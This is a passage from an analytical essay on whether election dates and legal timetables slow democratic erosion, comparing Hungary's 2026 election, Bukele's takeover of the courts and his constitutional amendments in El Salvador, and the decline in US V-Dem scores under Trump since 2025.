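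Fidesz had designed the electoral system to strengthen the largest party, and that system gave its opponent, Tisza, enough seats to undo Fidesz's work. Voters choose 106 members in single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins. Another rule counts some of the winners' surplus votes again when allocating the remaining seats. Tisza would have won two thirds of the seats even without this second rule, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Fidesz had won 135 seats under the same system in 2022, two more than it needed for a two-thirds majority.

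Tisza gained the power to reverse erosion as soon as it won the election. Tusk's government won only an ordinary majority in 2023 and still had to wait for judges' terms to end. An election can therefore end erosion on schedule without giving the new government the means to repair the damage.

### Binding dates or misjudged support?

These defeats might show that election dates bind even powerful incumbents, or only that the incumbents expected to win and so had no reason to move or cancel the elections.

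Comparative research gives some support to the second view. In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell compared five democracies that survived an assault by their own leaders with similar ones that broke down. In every survivor, the leader had overestimated their popular support and underestimated the institutions that could still act. Leaders who avoided these errors, often by blaming an enemy for the country's problems, tended to stay in power. But the study covers only nine cases, and it counts Hungary as a democracy that broke down in 2018, although Hungarian voters removed the government eight years later.

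Versteeg and colleagues suggest why such errors are common. People who fear the government may tell pollsters that they support it, so a small protest can reveal far more discontent than the leader expected. McKie disagrees, at least about term limits. Failed attempts to evade them occurred where elections were moderately competitive, more competitive than where attempts succeeded but less competitive than where presidents did not try. She concludes that these presidents took a risk in borderline conditions and did not grossly misjudge their chances.

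Fidesz had reason to expect defeat in April 2026, because opinion polls had predicted a Tisza victory (The Brussels Times, *Elections in Hungary fall again short of international standards say election observers*). The government also had emergency powers and was ruling partly by decree under a "state of danger" that ran until 13 May, a month after the vote. Laczó (2026) wrote two days after the election that many people had feared the government would escalate further and declare a state of emergency. It did not, and Orbán conceded on election night.

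Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, argues that large-scale fraud or harsher repression would have damaged Fidesz too much, because the government's claim to legitimacy rested on winning elections and the economy depended on foreign investment. If she is right, the election date did bind Fidesz, though the consequences of breaking it constrained the party more than any court or commission could.

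Fidesz probably made its main misjudgment much earlier, when it built an electoral system on the assumption that it would remain the largest party. That assumption was reasonable while several opposition parties divided the vote. Tisza became a serious rival only in 2024, which left Fidesz two years to respond, and the changes it made in that time were not enough. A fixed election date matters most in this situation, because without one Fidesz could have waited for the economy to recover or for Magyar's popularity to fade.

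Even so, the election dates did little to slow Fidesz or PiS, since both had taken over their constitutional courts within a single term. Elections did eventually limit how long each government had.

Regular elections also affect what opponents do. Williamson and colleagues cite research by Matthew Cleary and Aykut Öztürk, who found that democracy is more likely to break down if the opposition tries to remove an eroding incumbent by irregular means instead of waiting for the next election. Waiting makes sense only if opponents believe the vote will take place and they can win it. In Hungary, smaller parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, and volunteers monitored the polls in places with a history of vote-buying. Végh credits these efforts with part of the result. They would have been much harder to organize without a known election date.

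## El Salvador, 2019 to 2027: some calendars kept, others broken

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in June 2019 under a constitution that barred consecutive terms, and he is now running for his third in a row. *Nayib Bukele's route to erasing limits on power in El Salvador* (Avelar, 2026) recounts that he defended the ban in 2013, when he was a small-town mayor, saying it stopped presidents from using their power to stay in office. Avelar estimates that Bukele has done in seven years what took Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua much longer. His government waited for some legal dates and disregarded others, so the two can be compared within a single case.

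### The wait for an assembly

El Salvador elected its presidents and legislators on separate schedules, so Bukele inherited an opposition-controlled assembly whose term ran until the end of April 2021. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to press legislators to approve a security loan, but he left without a vote. A year later his party, Nuevas Ideas, and its allies won more than two thirds of the seats.

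The new assembly first met on 1 May 2021. That day it removed and replaced all the judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that rules on whether laws are constitutional. It also replaced the attorney general. The assembly gave the judges no hearing before dismissing them and skipped the constitution's procedure for choosing their successors, according to Olmedo (2025) in *From Term Limits to No Limits*.

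The new assembly replaced the judges on its first day, as early as the legislative calendar allowed. Bukele had waited 23 months for a friendly assembly, and the calendar probably delayed him, since he had already tried to pressure the previous assembly. The replacement judges were ready that day, so any search for them added no further delay.

The step came years early by the judges' own calendar. Supreme Court judges serve nine years, and the assembly fills a third of the 15 seats every three years. Most of the Constitutional Chamber's five judges had joined the court in 2018, so their terms ran to 2027. Bukele's term was due to end in June 2024, well before ordinary turnover could have given him control of the chamber.

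At the end of June 2021, the assembly filled five more Supreme Court seats in a regular renewal. Together with the May appointments, this gave the new majority ten of the 15 seats. With regular renewals alone, it would have had five seats in 2021 and ten only in 2024.

On 31 August the assembly passed a law retiring lower-court judges who were over 60 or had served for 30 years, roughly a third of the judiciary. The law resembled the Hungarian and Polish reforms, except that the government had already taken over the highest court. The Supreme Court could exempt judges it wanted to keep, so the law also gave the remaining older judges a reason to please the court.

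Courts abroad were unlikely to quickly reverse El Salvador's removal of its constitutional judges. Honduras had replaced constitutional judges in a similar way in 2012, and Olmedo notes that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights did not rule against such removals until 2023.

### The re-election ruling

Six provisions of the constitution protected the ban on consecutive terms. One of them stripped citizens of their political rights for promoting re-election. In 2014 the Constitutional Chamber ruled that a former president must sit out two full terms before running again. Because terms last five years, Bukele could not have returned to office before June 2034 under that ruling.

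On 3 September 2021 the new judges ruled that Bukele could run in 2024, reasoning that the ban applied to the previous president and not the sitting one. The ruling came about four months after their appointment and 29 months before the election, so no deadline was pressing. The four-month gap may reflect legal work or a choice of timing, but the dates don't show which.

Within 27 months of taking office, Bukele controlled the assembly and the constitutional court and had permission to stay for a second term. He had spent 23 of those months waiting to gain control of the assembly. If the legal work had been instant, he would have reached the same position at most four months sooner.

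Nord and colleagues write that El Salvador's fall on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2019–2021 has few parallels other than military coups. V-Dem dates the start of the decline to 2017, two years before Bukele took office, and the country had lost 0.375 points by 2025. Hungary's score fell by just under 0.03 points a year, while El Salvador's fell by an average of about 0.047 over those eight years. The decline was faster than this average in Bukele's first years.

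Bukele also had no majority in the assembly for almost two years of the period from 2019 to 2021, so some of the fall probably reflects actions that needed no legislation, such as bringing soldiers into the chamber. Yearly scores are too coarse to separate these actions from what the new assembly did in its first four months.

### A change of legislature without an election in between

Constitutional amendments needed approval from two successive assemblies, by a simple majority in the first and two thirds in the second. In the 84-seat assembly this meant 43 votes and then 56, according to *Nuevas Ideas reforms Constitution despite timeline prohibitions* (2024), an article on El Salvador Now, a site that republishes Salvadoran news in translation.

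The rule had stopped amendments before. In 2005 the assembly approved a ban on same-sex marriage, but it lapsed because the next assembly did not ratify it (*Bukele’s deputies unexpectedly approve express constitutional reform mechanism in El Salvador*, El Salvador Now, 2024). Ana Figueroa, a Nuevas Ideas legislator, counted 14 amendments that assemblies had ratified since 1983, about a quarter of the total, and 39 that they had not (*El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency*, El Salvador in English, 2024).

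Nuevas Ideas could have held the first vote on a constitutional amendment on any day from 1 May 2021. It could also wait almost three years without delaying ratification, because the next assembly could not ratify the amendment before 1 May 2024.

The party waited until the outgoing assembly's last session, on 29 April 2024, to pass the amendment, with 66 of 84 votes. It would let a single assembly both approve and ratify constitutional changes with the votes of three quarters of its members. If the vote had been delayed by a few days, the new assembly would have had to approve the amendment itself and leave ratification to the assembly elected in 2027.

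Acting so late also denied voters a say on the proposal, because they had already elected the next assembly in February. Earlier court rulings had required an election after the first vote so that the public could judge the amendment. Nuevas Ideas kept the change of legislature between the two votes but not the election. The rule was meant to delay amendments by years, but this timing cut the required delay to two days.

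The assembly also used a waiver of procedure, which lets it vote on a proposal at once instead of sending it to a committee first. The constitution permits this, but *La Constitución de El Salvador en peligro* (2024), a report by the human rights group DPLF, says it should be exceptional and justified. The report documents repeated use without any stated reason for urgency, including for legal changes that led to the judges' removal in 2021. In April 2024 the party changed the agenda during the session, and the text of the constitutional reform became known only then, according to El Salvador Now's *Organizations Reject “Hasty” Constitutional Reform* (2024).

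Figueroa defended the amendment as an extra safeguard, because three quarters is a higher threshold than two thirds. That argument would be reasonable in an assembly with a strong opposition. In the new 60-seat assembly, however, an amendment needed 45 votes and the governing bloc had 57, as *Constitutional reform could allow restriction of rights in El Salvador, attorney says* (El Salvador Now, 2025) points out.

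Citizens challenged the vote in May 2024, alleging fraudulent use of the waiver, according to El Diario de Hoy's *Uso fraudulento de la dispensa de trámites en reforma constitucional, señala demanda* (2024). They had to file with the Constitutional Chamber, whose judges Nuevas Ideas had installed.

The party rushed the first vote but not the second. The new assembly could have ratified the amendment as early as 1 May 2024 but waited until 29 January 2025. The text was finished and the votes were secure, so neither the calendar nor a shortage of labor explains the nine-month delay. Bukele had little reason to hurry, because his second term ran to 2029.

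The assembly used its new power within weeks. In February 2025 it abolished public funding for political parties through an amendment that took about two weeks, according to El Salvador Now's *El Salvador ratifies constitutional reform leaving political parties without public funding* (2025).

### Same-day ratification

On 31 July 2025 the assembly voted 57 to 3 to approve and ratify amendments that allowed indefinite re-election, lengthened presidential terms from five years to six and abolished the second round of presidential elections. According to Olmedo, the whole process took three hours and 47 minutes. *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (El Salvador Now, 2025) gives a longer time, from 4:34 to 9:57 p.m.

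Even under the new rule, the government had to publish an amendment in the official gazette between approval and ratification. Christian Guevara, who led the Nuevas Ideas legislators, held up certificates stating that the gazette had published the texts that day. He then asked for a waiver of procedure, and the assembly ratified the amendments without a speech from any member of his party. The latest edition on the gazette's website was a week old at the time, and the new one had still not appeared by midday on 1 August.

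Under the old rule, the amendments could not have been ratified until the assembly due in May 2027, so the new rule saved about 21 months. But the constitution also forbade any change to the clauses on alternation, the principle that the presidency must change hands, and the 2024 amendment had left that prohibition in place. Olmedo argues that the July amendments therefore broke even the rules the government had written for itself. If he is right, the change to re-election would have been unlawful whenever it was ratified.

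Nuevas Ideas could also have moved faster without its new rule. If it had put the re-election amendment to a vote on 29 April 2024, the next assembly could have ratified it two days later, 15 months earlier than it did. That amendment would have faced the same objection about alternation. Bukele was then about to start a second term that many lawyers considered unconstitutional, and he may have preferred not to draw attention to a third. A technical change to the amendment procedure was less likely to alarm people.

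### An election brought forward

The July amendments shortened Bukele's current term by two years, to 1 June 2027, and brought the presidential election forward to coincide with the legislative and municipal ones. Incumbents who change an election date usually postpone it. The ruling party said the reform would cut election costs and bring stability. It also means Bukele faces voters while he is popular and, as Colón and Ramazzini (2026) observe in *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition*, while his ally Donald Trump is still in office. If he wins, he can stay until 2033, for a total of 14 years in power.

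The vote is due on 28 February 2027. The electoral tribunal registered Bukele's candidacy in a resolution dated 20 November 2026, according to 14ymedio's *El Tribunal Supremo oficializa la candidatura de Bukele* (2026). In a telephone poll of 1,200 people that month, 60.4 percent named Bukele as the best candidate for president and 2.2 percent named his nearest rival, Rafael Aguirre of the left-wing FMLN (Saldarriaga Valverde, *El Salvador*, 2026).

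The contest is also far from equal. Colón and Ramazzini report that the state has refused to pay opposition parties public funding it owed them. The tribunal's president is a ruling-party insider and a relative of the assembly's president. Support for Bukele's party is less clear than support for him. In the November poll, 55.1 percent chose Nuevas Ideas and 41.2 percent named no party, according to The Rio Times' *Bukele's Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026).

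### Adding up the time

| Step | Earliest date under the old rules | Actual date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly majority in the assembly | 1 May 2021 | 1 May 2021 | None |
| Friendly majority on the Constitutional Chamber | 2027 | 1 May 2021 | About 6 years early |
| Bukele's second term begins | June 2034 | June 2024 | 10 years early |
| New amendment rule ratified | 1 May 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 9 months late |
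| Six-year terms and re-election ratified | May 2027, if lawful at all | 31 July 2025 | At least 21 months early |
| Next presidential election | 2029 | 28 February 2027 | 2 years early |

The years saved cannot be added together, because the periods overlap and some steps depended on others. Without the takeover of the Constitutional Chamber on 1 May 2021, Bukele would probably have left office in June 2024, and the later steps would have needed a successor willing to take them. The six years in the table therefore understate the takeover's importance.

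The vote on indefinite re-election came 74 months after Bukele's inauguration. He spent the first 23 months waiting for a friendly assembly. Another 36 passed before a second assembly could ratify amendments, but they count as waiting only if he already wanted indefinite re-election in 2021. Waiting therefore took up between 31 and 80 percent of the period.

No fixed calendar required the last 15 months of delay. The work involved probably accounts for a few weeks at most, since the amendments were short and the votes were certain. Much of the preparation, such as choosing judges, could be done during the required waits. Political choice better explains the rest of the delay.

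### Was it only popularity?

A leader as popular as Bukele might have moved this fast under any calendar. In the November 2026 poll, 88.1 percent of respondents approved of his work. When attempts to extend presidents' terms have failed elsewhere, popular resistance has usually been the reason, and a president with such ratings has little to fear from it. His popularity also won him control of the assembly, which he needed to remove the judges.

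Fear may inflate these figures. Olmedo cites a survey from around the time of the 2025 amendments in which 67.3 percent had some or a lot of confidence in the president, but 57.9 percent thought it likely that criticizing him or the government could bring negative consequences. But a lead of 58 points is too large for fear alone to explain.

Much of Bukele's support comes from a crackdown on gangs under a state of emergency that began in March 2022. Police and soldiers have arrested more than 87,000 people, and more than 400 have died in custody, according to 14ymedio. The crackdown cannot explain the takeover of the courts, which happened ten months earlier, but the 2021 election had already shown that Bukele was popular.

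Popularity does not explain the timing of that takeover either. Despite his popularity, Bukele could not control the assembly until its term ended, and he then acted within a day. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe was also very popular when he sought a third term, but an independent constitutional court stopped him. Bukele had already replaced El Salvador's constitutional court by the time he needed its permission.

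Bukele's popularity should also have made the slower route safe. Nuevas Ideas could have published its amendment before the February 2024 election, which it won easily, and then claimed a mandate to ratify it. It waited until after the vote to reveal the text, which suggests that the party did not expect Bukele's supporters to back every change it wanted.

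## The United States since 2025: a fast decline with most calendars intact

Donald Trump began his second term as US president in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers of Congress, whereas Nayib Bukele had to wait 23 months for a friendly legislature. The US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell further in 2025 than in any other year since the records began in 1789. Nord and colleagues put the score at 0.79 in 2023. It fell by 0.04 in 2024 and by another 0.18 in 2025, which returned it to its 1965 level and moved the United States from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries.

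| V-Dem score (0 to 1) | Before the decline (2023 or 2024) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |

V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, said Trump had brought about the decline in US democracy "in only one year", in an interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026). A comparable decline took over four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. This comparison covers a few prominent cases and leaves out El Salvador, where democracy also declined unusually fast.

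These figures are evidence against the claim that calendars set the pace of erosion. Nobody amended the US Constitution, enlarged the Supreme Court or moved a national election, yet the US score fell about six times as fast as Hungary's did on average.

Part of the explanation is that much of the waiting took place before Trump's second term. By the end of 2020, six of the nine Supreme Court justices were Republican appointees, three of them appointed by Trump, so he did not need to wait for vacancies, which have lately occurred about once every three years. His allies also used his four years out of office after the 2020 election to plan a second term. V-Dem dates the episode from 2024, so it leaves out this preparation. But the head start explains only why Trump could begin at once, not why so little of what followed had to wait for a scheduled date.

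### Orders instead of laws

Trump governed mainly through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress. He signed 225 of them in 2025. Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters such as tax deadlines after natural disasters. The number of orders alone proves little, since Franklin Roosevelt averaged about 300 a year, but some of Trump's made changes that normally require a law. Nord and colleagues note that an order to "reevaluate" foreign aid in effect eliminated several agencies and institutes that Congress had created.

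Bills moved much more slowly, even when Trump wanted them. The SAVE Act would require people to show proof of citizenship documents when registering to vote. The House passed it in April 2025, but the Senate did not begin its debate until March 2026, although Trump had called the bill a top priority, according to Verfassungsblog. Trump tried to impose a similar requirement by executive order in March 2025. A federal judge permanently blocked that requirement in October because the Constitution leaves election rules to the states and Congress.

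Orders worked better for spending. The Constitution gives Congress control of federal money, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 sets a timetable for presidents who do not want to spend what Congress has approved. A president may ask Congress to cancel the money and may withhold it for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the administration has to spend it. Nord and colleagues report that the Trump administration repeatedly canceled or moved funds without going through Congress.

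The administration also used the timetable to help override a spending decision by Congress. In late August 2025 it asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The administration's authority to spend that money expired on 30 September, before the end of the 45-day waiting period meant to protect Congress's decisions, so the money would lapse even if Congress did nothing. The Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit continued.

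Congress did not object to much of this. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, the score for oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and the score for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3. At these levels, Congress is unlikely to question illegal or unethical conduct by the administration.

Fixed calendars do little to slow the loss of legislative oversight, because a legislature can stop supervising the president on any day, without a vote. With little supervision from Congress, most of the resistance fell to the courts. By early 2026 opponents had filed more than 600 lawsuits against the administration, and almost 200 cases had reached federal appeals courts.

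### Fixed terms and time limits

Some steps had a calendar, and Trump bypassed several. Four days after his inauguration, he dismissed the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of at least 17 federal agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The ruling came eight months after the dismissals, much longer than the notice period Trump had skipped.

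Longer terms did not protect the heads of most independent agencies either. Trump dismissed dozens of officials from boards and commissions whose members he could lawfully remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of at least eight agencies sued.

The decisive case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and whose members serve seven-year terms. Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, more than four years before Slaughter's term was due to end. A federal judge ruled for Slaughter in July, but the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

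On 29 June 2026 the court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect such commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the officials who use it. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal, and that independent agencies date back to 1887.

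Trump could have had a Republican majority on the FTC without firing anyone, because the president's party normally holds three of the five seats. The dismissals removed the minority, whose members could see the agency's work from inside and criticize it in public. At the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, firing Gwynne Wilcox left two members, one too few for a quorum, so the board could not decide cases for most of 2025.

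The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, kept its protection. Its governors serve terms of up to 14 years. In August 2025 Trump told Governor Lisa Cook that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, and declared her removed. Cook sued, and a district court kept her in office during the case (Paul Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*).

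The Supreme Court decided her case on the same day as Slaughter's, and Roberts wrote both opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters in Slaughter's case asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt.

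Interim orders mattered as much here as they had for judges in Hungary and Poland. Cook kept working throughout her case, while Slaughter was out of office for almost all of the 15 months between her dismissal and the final ruling.

Time limits on temporary officials held up better. An acting official can usually serve for 210 days without Senate approval, or 300 at the start of a presidency. The attorney general can appoint an interim US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor in a district, for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose someone else. When Alina Habba, one of Trump's former lawyers, reached that limit in New Jersey in July 2025, the judges chose her deputy. The attorney general fired the deputy and gave Habba a new title intended to let her continue. A district court and then an appeals court ruled that she was serving unlawfully, and she resigned in December.

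In Virginia, a legal deadline seems to have made the administration hurry. Prosecutors had until 30 September 2025 to charge James Comey, a former FBI director whom Trump regards as an enemy, with lying to Congress. Lindsey Halligan became interim US attorney on 22 September and obtained an indictment three days later. In November a judge dismissed the case because the attorney general's 120-day power to fill the post had run out under a previous interim appointee, before Halligan was appointed. The government appealed, but by then the deadline for charging Comey had passed.

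These limits delayed nobody by more than a few months, and courts took months to enforce them. They were still more effective than the commissioners' seven-year terms, perhaps partly because they restrict how long an official can serve without the Senate's approval. The terms restricted whom the president could fire, and this Supreme Court was already inclined to leave that decision to the president.

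### New districts between censuses

States redraw their congressional districts every ten years, after the census. Federal law does not prohibit more frequent redrawing, but only two states had done it voluntarily between 1970 and 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Redistricting ahead of the 2026 elections*. In the summer of 2025, Trump urged Texas to draw new districts. Texas adopted a map meant to win Republicans up to five more seats, and California responded with one meant to win Democrats five, according to PBS's *The latest congressional redistricting changes and what to know*.

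More states followed, although Indiana's Republican-led Senate rejected a new map in December 2025. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court limited how the Voting Rights Act can be used to create districts where most voters are Black or Hispanic. Florida and Tennessee had redrawn their maps within weeks, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. House redistricting*. PBS reports that by then Republicans believed the new maps had given them a chance at 14 more seats.

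The ten-year cycle was only a custom, so it was easy to break. The election calendar was a more serious constraint. Bloomberg Government's *Court's Louisiana Decision Upends Redistricting* (2026) noted on the day of the ruling that the decision might have little effect in 2026, because some states had already held primaries and many had closed candidate registration. Alabama's legislature got around this by providing for special primaries in the affected districts if the courts allowed a new map.

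An approaching election could also help keep a new map in place. A panel of federal judges blocked Texas's new map in November 2025, but the Supreme Court restored it in December, partly because the primary campaign had already begun.

In Virginia, Democrats had to amend the state constitution before they could redraw the map, which required two votes in the legislature with an election in between. They held the first vote in late October 2025, less than a week before the election and well after early voting had started. As in El Salvador, the timing kept the required wait short and gave voters little chance to react. Voters approved the amendment in April 2026, but the state's Supreme Court blocked the map.

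Missouri's Republicans also failed to use their new map. The state's highest court kept the 2022 districts in place, and the US Supreme Court twice intervened in September 2026 to stop federal judges from imposing the new ones, according to a tracker at Loyola Law School. In November, voters rejected the new map in a referendum.

It is disputed how much Republicans gained from the redistricting. According to Cameron's *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026), they lost all nine of the redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or leaning Democratic. The National Democratic Redistricting Committee, which campaigns against Republican maps, found in a memo that Republicans made no net gains in the states where they had targeted Democratic seats (News From The States, *Trump's gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats*, 2026).

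Net seat gains are a poor test of the new maps because Republicans lost votes almost everywhere. A better test is to compare the results with the seats they would have won in 2026 under the old maps. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, did this and found that the new maps saved Republicans several seats. The maps helped in Texas and Florida and may have backfired in North Carolina.

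A new map can backfire if it spreads a party's voters too thinly. Suppose a party wins five of a state's ten districts with 60 percent of the vote in each, then redraws the map so that it has 54 percent in seven. If its support falls by five points everywhere, it loses all seven, whereas it would have kept five under the old map.

Several seats made little difference in November 2026, but they would matter in a close election. In December 2025 Republicans held the House by 220 seats to 213.

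### What held

Life tenure kept federal judges in office. Some Republicans proposed impeaching judges who had ruled against the administration, but removing a judge takes two thirds of the Senate, which Republicans never had. The administration filed misconduct complaints instead, and Trump insulted Supreme Court justices in public. Life tenure could not make the president obey court rulings, and Nord and colleagues found that the administration complied with them less in 2025.

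The two-term limit also held. The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so Trump has to leave on 20 January 2029. He has talked about a third term, and in January 2025 a Republican legislator proposed an amendment to allow one, but it did not advance. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and the approval of three quarters of the states.

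The midterm elections took place on schedule on 3 November 2026. In *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (2026), a V-Dem Institute press release, Lindberg had called them a critical test for American democracy. The date was hard to move because only Congress can change it, and House members' terms end on 3 January even if no election has been held.

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 44, with four races still undecided on 22 November, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also won 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. They last won that many House seats in 1992.

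Trump disputed the result after first seeming to accept it. A week before the vote, he promised to respect the outcome "if they're honest elections" (Schneid, *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*, 2026). On 9 November he wrote that some batches of early votes had been impossibly large, and he blamed voting machines. He did not identify the machines or offer evidence of fraud (AFP, *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat*, 2026).

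Not all Republicans agreed with him. The day after the election, an Arizona county official warned fellow Republicans to stop denying election results, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026). By late November the White House was warning Democrats about the investigations they were planning, which suggests it expected them to take control of Congress.

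### What Congress can change from January 2027

Republicans keep their majorities until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The Associated Press's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026) nevertheless describes another major Republican legislative package as unlikely, with defeated legislators preparing to leave office. After that date, what Democrats can do depends on how many Republican votes each step needs.

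| Step | Votes required | Republican votes Democrats need |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and testimony, or impeach the president | Majority of the House | None |
| Reject a nominee | Majority of the Senate | None |
| End debate on an ordinary bill | 60 senators | 4 |
| Remove an impeached president | Two thirds of the Senate | 11 |
| Override a veto | Two thirds of both chambers | About 32 in the House and 11 in the Senate |

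Democrats can therefore restore oversight quickly but will struggle to change the law. They plan to investigate, among other things, how Trump's family has grown richer since he returned to office. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out impeachment. Trump has threatened to veto their bills, though he told Politico he did not want to spend two years doing so.

Congress probably cannot restore agency heads' protection from dismissal, since the Supreme Court has found such protection unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead take powers away from the agencies, or require members of both parties to agree before a commission acts. Trump could veto either change, and Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto a law that reduced presidential power over regulation.

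The Senate can block nominees without the president's signature. Doing so may eventually leave an agency with a quorum rule unable to act. It also gives Trump more reason to rely on temporary officials, so the limits on how long those officials can serve will matter more than they did under a friendly Senate.

### How far to trust the measure

The estimated speed of the American decline comes from a score that rests largely on expert judgment. Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned such scores in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic while democracy changed little. Researchers connected with V-Dem replied that objective indicators can miss subtle erosion, and said they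 had found little sign of growing pessimism among their experts.

That exchange predates Trump's second term and concerned the world average, so it does not settle the American case. American elections look healthy on the kind of evidence Little and Meng use, since the governing party lost both chambers by wide margins even after redrawing districts in its favor. But other countable facts point to a real change in the president's power, such as his dismissal of dozens of protected commissioners and the inspectors general of 17 agencies.

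It is a matter of judgment whether this amounts to a fall of 0.18 in one year rather than 0.10. Comparing speeds is even harder, because different people rate Hungary and the United States. Experts who watched Hungary in 2011 had few recent examples to learn from and may have lowered their scores slowly. By 2025 the pattern was familiar, so experts may have marked the United States down sooner for similar conduct, which would explain some of the difference in speed.

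The index may also have understated the decline. V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still relies on the 2024 elections, which they considered free and fair. The 2026 score will include the midterms, and V-Dem has warned that the United States will fall further if its election ratings drop. The new maps and Trump's claims of fraud could lower those ratings, but the opposition's victory should support them.

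Other trackers also show a sharp decline, but most of them, like V-Dem, rely on expert judgment and so cannot confirm its result independently. In Bright Line Watch's regular survey of American political scientists, the average rating of American democracy fell from 67 to 55 on a 100-point scale between November 2024 and February 2025. Trump had then been in office for only a few weeks and Congress had passed almost nothing, which fits the view that the fastest changes needed no legislation.

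The Trump Action Tracker, led by Christina Pagel of University College London, lists actions and statements that echo those of authoritarian governments. Nord and colleagues cite its total of 2,651, of which the tracker classes 704 as directly undermining democracy. There is no equivalent count for earlier presidents, and because the list includes statements, it is a poor measure of how much power has changed hands.

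### Is the fast part easier to reverse?

The score for legislative constraints fell furthest in 2025, but it is probably also the easiest to restore, because Congress still has the legal powers it stopped using. A hostile majority can use them again from January, and V-Dem's scores for oversight and investigation may then rise about as quickly as they fell. Some of the fall may reflect one party controlling both Congress and the presidency, which also happens in healthy democracies.

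Executive orders are also easy for a willing president to reverse. Any successor can revoke Trump's orders on the first day in office, but an elected successor cannot take office before January 2029. Orbán's changes in Hungary were harder to undo because he had written many of them into the constitution.

The *Slaughter* ruling will last longer than any executive order, but it may also speed up repair. A Democratic president in 2029 could dismiss Trump's commissioners immediately, whereas long terms protected Fidesz's appointees in Hungary. But the agencies would still not be independent, and each new president could replace their leaders.

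Other losses happened quickly but will take years to repair. More than 300,000 employees left the federal government in 2025, and about 70 percent of the lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division left after its priorities changed. A new administration can advertise those jobs at once but cannot quickly replace the lost experience. No successor can withdraw the pardons Trump gave on his first day to about 1,500 people convicted over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The judges he has appointed for life will also stay after he leaves office.

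Past recoveries have varied. During Trump's first term the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.85 to 0.73, and by 2023 it had regained only half of the loss. Poland was still below its 2015 level in 2025, two years after PiS lost its majority. Guatemala recovered completely within about two years of its 2023 election, and its score is now slightly higher than before its decline began.

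## Why incumbents keep to timetables they could break

Donald Trump skipped the 30 days' notice that the law requires before a president dismisses inspectors general, but the 2026 midterm elections took place on time. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele let an opposition-controlled assembly finish its term, and then the next assembly, which his party controlled, removed constitutional judges about six years before their terms ended. A constitution cannot enforce its own dates, and the government that might break them usually commands the police. Incumbents who keep to a date must either expect that breaking it would harm them or see some advantage in going slowly.

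### Why an obvious breach is risky

Citizens and officials can often stop a breach if enough of them act together, but few want to act alone. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) describes this as a coordination problem. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) summarizes Weingast's model, in which a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups and only a joint challenge can reverse the violation. If each group ignores violations against the other, the ruler can abuse them one at a time. But each may defend the other if it expects to lose the other's help by standing aside.

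Suppose 1,000 people in the imaginary republic, including judges, officials and union leaders, would like to defend the constitution. Resistance succeeds if at least 600 of them join in. If fewer do, the government punishes everyone who took part. Each person therefore resists only if they expect at least 599 others to do the same.

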